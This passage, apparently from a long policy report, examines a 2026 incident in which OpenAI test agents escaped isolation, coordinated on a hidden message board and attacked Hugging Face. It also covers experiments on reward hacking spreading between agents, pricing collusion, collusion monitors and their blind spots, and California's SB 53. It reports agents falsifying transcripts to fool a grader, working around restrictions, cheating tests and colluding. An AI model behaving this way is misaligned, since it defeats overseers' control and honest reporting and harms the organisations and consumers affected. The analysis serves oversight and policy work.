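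Even the larger set was incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they occurred. Some agents had also communicated through other services. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. That is good coverage for an investigation after the fact, but less complete than a proper audit trail.

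About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Those the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the falsifications were meant mainly to deceive the automated grader, rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI does not say whether they are. The obvious safeguard is to keep the authoritative record where agents cannot reach it and compare it with a second, independently made record.

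Hugging Face's logs provided a second record of part of the attack. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by combining its own logs with others that the agents had left on an outside computer. But noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, because the agents had encoded the rest.

### How much a person could have read

If OpenAI had asked people to read the message board as it filled up, they would have had about five days' worth of activity to cover, totaling 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 583 hours. That would require five people reading around the clock, or roughly 15 working eight-hour shifts, which a large company could afford for one channel.

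Some of the material would take far longer than thirty seconds to read, though. Thousands of the items were files, of which Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 but opened far fewer. Many messages also made little sense without the surrounding work, which was in transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A transcript of just one million tokens is about 750,000 words and would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

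Those figures also apply only if the reader already knows which agents matter. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Its wider review covered more than 7 billion records of agent runs, according to Arent's notes on a talk two OpenAI researchers gave about the incident.

Both sets of investigators used AI to read the material. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because the material looked like an attack, and then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. A monitoring standard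 that relies on AI readers should therefore require a different model from the one being monitored, and some human checking.

The amount of material to read explains why the reconstruction was slow, but not why OpenAI missed the danger in June. Responders had already seen the board, and one message on it was enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. But they had no rule that made such communication a reason to stop.

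### Anthropic's report and other disclosures

Other companies have also had incidents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said over the summer that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Meta and Google later admitted to similar cases, though Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

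On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked it as spam. Anthropic found and reported the tip about two months later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

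The false tip did much less harm than the attack on Hugging Face but took far longer to discover. Hundreds of agents attacking a company cause outages and trigger alarms, while one submission to a web form looks like ordinary traffic. Tools that look for unusual volume tend to miss it, and the police could not have known that an AI system had sent it. The tip would have been discovered sooner only if someone had checked a record of what the agent did on outside websites.

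OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, although Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that others in the industry soon wanted to know more. OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal that an agent had got into a government health statistics website on 18 June. OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). The wiki incident suggests that the coordination in July was not a one-off, but the outside investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

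### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot". It sees the incident as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed, and that real loss of control is now possible.

Critics reply that this makes a security failure sound like a machine uprising. Glyn Moody argues in Techdirt that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures the important issues. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its author's conviction. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues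 OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI's own report contains much of the evidence for this objection. The company gave agents impossible tasks and, in some cases, enough computing power to keep trying for days. It had trained its models to work in groups, and believes that this taught some of them to look for other agents even when they were supposed to work alone. During training, it had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. It left off protections that it gives its customers, and later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Its staff had seen the message board and let the tests continue. Saying that the agents "went rogue" leaves out these decisions, which include most of what a regulator could require a company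 to change.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but it doesn't fully explain what they did together. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents gave up their own chances in order to help the rest. A company that tested one agent at a time would therefore have underestimated what 700 could do together.

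Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening. Stix and colleagues would almost certainly class it as a deviation, since nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. It fits the EU code's definition better, because for several days nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents or knew that they needed stopping. The most useful answer comes from asking, as Chin and colleagues do, who lost control of which goal. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI lost control of its goal of keeping the agents isolated, and some of its staff could see this at the time.

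## Experiments on how agents influence and collude with one another

It is hard to tell from the July 2026 incident how strongly the agents influenced one another. Agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, so some might have misbehaved without it. Experimenters can separate the agents' influence on one another from their existing tendency to cheat by giving identical agents the same task and changing only what they see of each other's work.

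### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered all the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

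In the team conditions, agents could open a file of code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them, so it accepted cheating code and rejected honest code. The rates below come from several experiments, all on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
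|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| Only the task, plus a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
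| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to follow. Vaid traced this to the sentence about acceptance. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the result cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Vaid suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would help. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. An audit trail for a team of agents should therefore record which agent produced a bad piece of work, which agents opened it, and when they did.

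The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments on labels provide, because Vaid chose the neighbours of the planted cheater but not those of the agents that cheated later. On the second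 problem given to the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results also varied by model. Of the six frontier models, the five from OpenAI all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These percentages do not predict how often deployed agents will cheat, because every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But the same combination of automatic acceptance and shared work has also spread cheating outside Vaid's laboratory. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, a platform used by Google DeepMind's research agents added every accepted proof to a common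 library. Agents that browsed the library for good techniques found fraudulent proofs and reused them. The article's 14% is a share of all the agents, so it isn't comparable with Vaid's 94%, which counts only agents that had seen an accepted cheat.

### Agents that set prices

Economists have studied agents that cannot send messages and see only each other's prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adapted an older market model that several later studies also use. Two sellers each have an agent that sets a price in each of 300 rounds, then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions ask for long-run profit and never mention cooperation. Each unit costs 1 to make. A seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells this many units:

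100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. If each seller maximizes its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 each, which is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. If both sellers charged 1.92, either could earn about 41 in one round by cutting its price to 1.60, which would leave its rival with about 17. High prices therefore last only if both sellers refrain from undercutting.

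In Fish and colleagues' original experiments, GPT-4 agents priced above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions their profits came close to a monopolist's. To examine the cause, the researchers wrote a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's notes partway through a run, and the agent then set higher prices. In February 2026 they tested GPT-5.2 with the instructions that had led to near-monopoly profits. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, 22% above the competitive price and about 70% of the way from there to the monopoly price. Average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

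Other attempts to reproduce the effect had mixed results. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same two versions of the instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the version that stressed profit, but the average price was below that level with the version that mentioned undercutting.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and measured profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, GPT-5 scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37. Five of the six open models scored below zero, but the open models were small and already old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

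Prices can also depend on what information agents receive and how often they update their pricing, which an auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a harsher market, where all buyers go to the cheaper seller. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices well above cost. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically moved close to the competitive level. In separate tests of single changes, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most.

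Researchers disagree about whether high prices would survive in a real market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that simple experiments probably understate the danger, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the complications of a real market. Two identical, patient agents reached prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. It rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

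Keppo and colleagues have the better evidence, because they varied the market conditions, while *Collusion Risks* relies mostly on analogy with human sellers. Their results suggest that the danger is greatest where a few similar sellers use similar agents. Competitors could easily end up with similar agents by buying the same pricing product. The German filling stations are evidence that pricing software can raise margins in a real market, although that software predates language-model agents.

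Telling agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. The DeepSeek-R1 agents in *Collusion Risks* still tended to set high prices when their instructions forbade collusion, and in Garra's experiments a warning reduced high prices but did not eliminate them. Making agents expect to pay damages worked better, as did adding a third seller that set prices at random.

### How well monitors detect collusion

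An experimenter can detect high prices by calculating the competitive price from the formula. A competition authority usually cannot calculate that price because it does not know the demand for the product. Even if it could, a high price would not show which agent was responsible.

Reading the agents' reasoning might help detect collusion. Lee and Park conclude that it cannot be a safeguard on its own, but their title makes the stronger claim that it "cannot detect collusion". They measured how closely the agents' stated reasoning matched their pricing, but did not build a detector or report a false-alarm rate. The two Claude models often stated their cooperative intentions openly, so a reader could have caught some of the collusion.

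Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, did measure how well monitors detect collusion. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 runs, some agents had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the option that the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 runs had no collusion, although in some of them agents coordinated honestly or refused the secret instructions. The monitors had to decide whether to flag each run before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman set the threshold so that the monitors wrongly flagged 1% of the runs without collusion.

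| Monitor | What it reads | Collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two AI judges | Public messages | 25% |
| Trained text classifiers | Public messages | 18–20% |
| Classifier given each agent's stated position | Which option each agent argued for in public | 5% |
| Previously published probe method, retrained | The model's internal activity | 6% |
| Strongest probe | The model's internal activity | 86% |
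| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | The model's internal activity | 45% |

A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced the published method in the table, which separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman show that this success was misleading. In the earlier tests, all the colluders had been told to collude and none of the honest agents had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. The tests also ran after the vote, when the result revealed the collusion.

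The same caution applies to the 86%. When the model could see the secret instructions, the strongest probe could almost always tell agents that colluded from agents that refused. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and the private messages from the model's input, the probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe trained on decisions comes closer to detecting collusion itself, but it misses more than half of the attempts.

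The 5% is not a ceiling on what anyone could learn from the public record, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as one because no colluder argued for the target option in public in 57% of attempts. Their own table shows that AI judges and text classifiers caught several times as many attempts by reading the same messages, so wording and tone evidently carry some information. The largest commercial models might do better, but Mohsin and Rahman did not try them as judges.

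Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden when monitoring many groups of agents. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 groups collude. A monitor that catches 25% of them would find 25 and wrongly flag 999 honest groups, so only about one alarm in 41 would be real. The false-alarm rate may also rise when a monitor is used on a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest probe between committee decisions and code reviews without resetting the threshold, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest runs in one direction and 4% in the other.

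The committee experiments are a poor guide to collusion that agents begin without being told to. On records from another study, in which agents had started colluding by themselves and discussed it openly, the strongest probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts did well. That is some reason to keep reading messages even though text monitors did badly in the committees. Probes also require access to the internals of every agent's model, which a company renting a closed model does not have. Where agents from several developers interact, probably nobody has that access for all of them.

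### Why a model can pass alone and fail in a group

Testing a model alone leaves out what other agents would have given it. In Vaid's teams, the model and the rule against cheating stayed the same, but the shared file gave agents a method that worked and a label suggesting it was allowed.

Other agents also affect which actions are profitable. A seller cannot profit for long from a high price if its rival keeps undercutting it, so high prices depend on how both agents respond. Fish and colleagues first tested candidate models as monopolists and chose GPT-4 because it found the profitable price most reliably. A company choosing a pricing agent would probably have approved GPT-4 for the same reason, but a test with only one seller could not have shown how two such agents would affect customers.

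Larger groups are also more likely to include an agent that cheats. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of cheating, a single test run will probably find nothing, but a group of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one agent that cheats. When the other agents can see and copy what it did, cheating can become common even if agents rarely cheat on their own.

Developers could close part of this gap with little extra work. Many of Vaid's experiments showed a live agent a planted file, so a developer could still test one model at a time and add a file in which a teammate's cheat was accepted. That would measure the model's tendency to copy. But reproducing the pricing patterns that develop as agents respond to each other over hundreds of rounds would require several live agents, preferably including some from other developers.

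*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that agents pass such behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Testing agents is more useful than inspecting their instructions, but a certificate would cover only the tested set-up, since Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on what an agent can see. A seller that later gave its agent a full history of rivals' prices would need a new test, and a regulator would have to know about the change.

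## California's reporting law and the threshold the incident did not meet

California's law on serious AI incidents had been in effect for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The law requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

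### Who is covered and what they must disclose

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but most of the other duties apply only to large ones. The law places no duties on companies that only use a model, such as a bank that deploys a thousand agents.

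A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also address catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company decides what the framework says about each of these topics. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

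SB 53 does not require companies to address how agents affect one another, nor does it specify what they must log or how closely they must monitor a running system. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on prompts to restrain them. A company could describe that arrangement in its framework and still comply with the law.

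Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The July 2026 tests were internal, so these summaries were probably the state's best chance of learning beforehand that OpenAI was running hacking tests without its usual safeguards. But a company only summarises the assessments it has made. OpenAI's on-call staff had seen the agents' message board in June and decided that the test could continue, so the board probably would not have appeared in a summary of catastrophic risks.

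SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds rely on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

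- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident is then any of the following:

- Stolen weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
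- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception: a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the way the model does it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

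Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The Office of Emergency Services could ask for more, but the law doesn't require a developer to state how many agents took part, whether they communicated, whose systems they reached or what records survive.

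The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the organisation that the agents attacked. Members of the public can submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but the office has to review only those from developers. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals each year.

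### Applying the definition to July 2026

OpenAI is a large frontier developer, and SB 53 does not exempt internal tests from incident reporting. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack therefore depends on whether it fits one of the law's four incident categories.

| Category | What happened | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Agents copied private code and opened datasets, with no reported injury | No |
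| Catastrophic harm | Agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody directed, but the damage was far below the limits | No |
| Loss of control | Nobody was directing the agents for several days, but there was no reported injury | No |
| Deception | Agents falsified some records of their work | Arguable, but probably not |

The attack comes closest to catastrophic harm in the agents' conduct, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. Stolen code can also count as damage because SB 53 includes intangible property. But four code repositories and five datasets fall far short of the $1 billion threshold.

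SB 53 does not define loss of control, although researchers and governments disagree widely about what the term means. A definition would have made no difference in this case, because even under the broadest one, the incident would not qualify without a death or an injury.

The deception category is harder to rule out, because agents falsified parts of some transcripts. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply. But the deception mainly targeted an automated grader, and it is debatable whether a grader is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The condition about catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle, because it concerns the deception itself. The break-in may well show that such agents are dangerous, but the known falsifications were minor.

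The state's conclusion is therefore sound for three categories and reasonable for the fourth. Another lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report the deception as a precaution. Under SB 53, the developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and if it decides the event doesn't, the state may never learn of it.

### What a threshold based on harm misses

The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that reports should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A rule that mostly requires reports only after someone is injured is badly suited to that purpose. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are often the best warning, and OpenAI had several before the attack.

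If SB 53 had required a report whenever supposedly isolated agents communicated, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to file one, 15 days after its responders identified the message board on 27 June. The agents took the first internal data from Hugging Face on 11 July, so a lower threshold without a shorter deadline would not have ensured that the state was told beforehand. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 30 June, though SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test.

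The law also does not easily cover harm spread across many agents, because its $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. If 1,000 agents each did $2 million of damage in a separate break-in, the total would be $2 billion, but the state would have to show that the break-ins formed one incident. If the agents came from several developers, each company would know about only part of the damage and might correctly conclude that its part was too small to report.

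Price collusion would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, however large the loss. The law's list of conduct includes theft and extortion but not price-fixing. Pricing agents that keep prices high are also usually not evading their operators' control, since they are earning the profits their operators asked for.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so a change to the reporting threshold would have to start outside it.

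### The case for a high threshold, and Wiener's objection

A high threshold keeps serious reports from getting lost among trivial ones. An emergency office that received a report of every disobeyed instruction could overlook the serious reports, as Hugging Face overlooked its early security warnings. Reporting every case would also take companies' staff time, and the legislature particularly wanted to avoid burdening smaller developers.

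A duty based on injury is also clearer, because a company can usually establish whether someone was hurt, but two careful lawyers could disagree about whether an agent's behaviour shows "materially increased" risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a wider argument for California's approach, which starts with structured transparency and gathers evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a useful technology.

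Of these arguments, clarity is the most convincing. SB 53 covers a small number of developers, so the volume of reports is not the serious problem it would be if the law covered every agent that businesses use. California now alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all of those events happened within one year, reporting them would mean fewer than two reports a week. A law meant to gather evidence for later rules will gather little if most incidents don't have to be reported.

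Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had wanted a stronger law. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened a working group on frontier models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 that tried to turn the group's recommendations into law. After the Hugging Face attack, Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

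The text of SB 1047 supports him on incident reporting. It would have required developers to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, and both descriptions fit the July attack well. Developers would have had 72 hours from when they learned of the incident or had facts that gave them a reasonable belief that it had occurred, so they couldn't have waited until they fully understood what their agents were doing.

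OpenAI could still have argued in June that a message board did not increase the risk of critical harm. That argument would have been much harder to make once the agents were running commands on another company's servers. SB 1047 also imposed duties that had little to do with reporting, such as getting outside audits and being able to shut a model down. Newsom could have rejected those and kept the reporting rule, so the attack does not show that he should have signed the whole bill.

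New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill with a similar trigger, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December with changes that brought it closer to California's law, but the bill kept its 72-hour reporting deadline.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Listed events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
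| California's SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm, or listed events that provide evidence of an increased risk of it | 72 hours |

Illinois has also adopted a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In any state that copies California's definition, a developer can lawfully leave a near miss unreported.

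### The attorney general's lawsuit

California has had to seek information about the attack by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July.

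California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of a community. Neither requires the state to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

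The state argues that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed gives that claim some support. Whether OpenAI's conduct amounts to a public nuisance is a separate legal question, and the state still has to prove its case.

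The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This is the state's account of the admission, and the state doesn't explain in the complaint's opening pages what counted as a loss of control, so the number could include many small escapes that staff quickly contained. But the examples on those pages are serious. Agents got into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. These are all computer intrusions, and the state mentions no injury in any of them. If the other incidents are similar, most would probably fall below SB 53's threshold.

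The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. If this is accurate, the three outside researchers OpenAI invited in saw far more than the state attorney general did, even with the limits OpenAI set.

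OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents. If the problem affects the whole industry, that is a reason to require near-miss reports from every developer. A lawsuit can obtain records from only one company at a time, months after the event, and that company has reason to disclose as little as possible.

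### Sorting and checking the reports

A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and someone would have to decide which to read first and which to believe. The Carnegie report treats this as one of the main choices California still faces. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and one of their advisers has moved to OpenAI.

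*ARI's Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In an early example, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its latest model release, and OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

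If officials sorted reports of multi-agent incidents by the damage done so far, they would put the wrong ones first. The message board had done no visible harm by late June, so it would have ranked last. It would have ranked much higher if officials had asked whether agents had crossed a boundary set by their developer, whether other agents could copy them and whether they were still running. Officials could also look for these signs across reports from different companies, which might reveal agents spreading a method that no single developer would recognise as a wider problem.

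Checking a report of an attack requires records from both the developer and the victim. The Office of Emergency Services already accepts reports from developers and the public, so it could compare their accounts of an attack. It would need the reports to include times, affected systems and some way to identify the agents, but the law does not require the form to ask for any of these. The office could add these fields itself, although it cannot change which events developers have to report.

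### Federal proposals

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the Office of Emergency Services has approved it. The standard can come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chose the federal standard and then broke it would still violate SB 53. But the federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them even though its own rules remained in force.

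Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, would go further. In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general, including Bonta, opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left that provision out. Barmann reports that when California sued OpenAI a year later, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress.

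For incident reporting, a federal law's definition of an incident would matter as much as whether it overrode state laws. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the national standard and quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". A federal law that copied SB 53's threshold and overrode state laws would prevent California from requiring reports of incidents like the one in July.

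## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI told the European Union about the July attack, although California had decided that the attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. Under the EU AI Act, an incident can be serious without an injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the Act's reporting duty depends mainly on harm that has already happened, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers an unreleased model.

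### Separate duties for models and for systems

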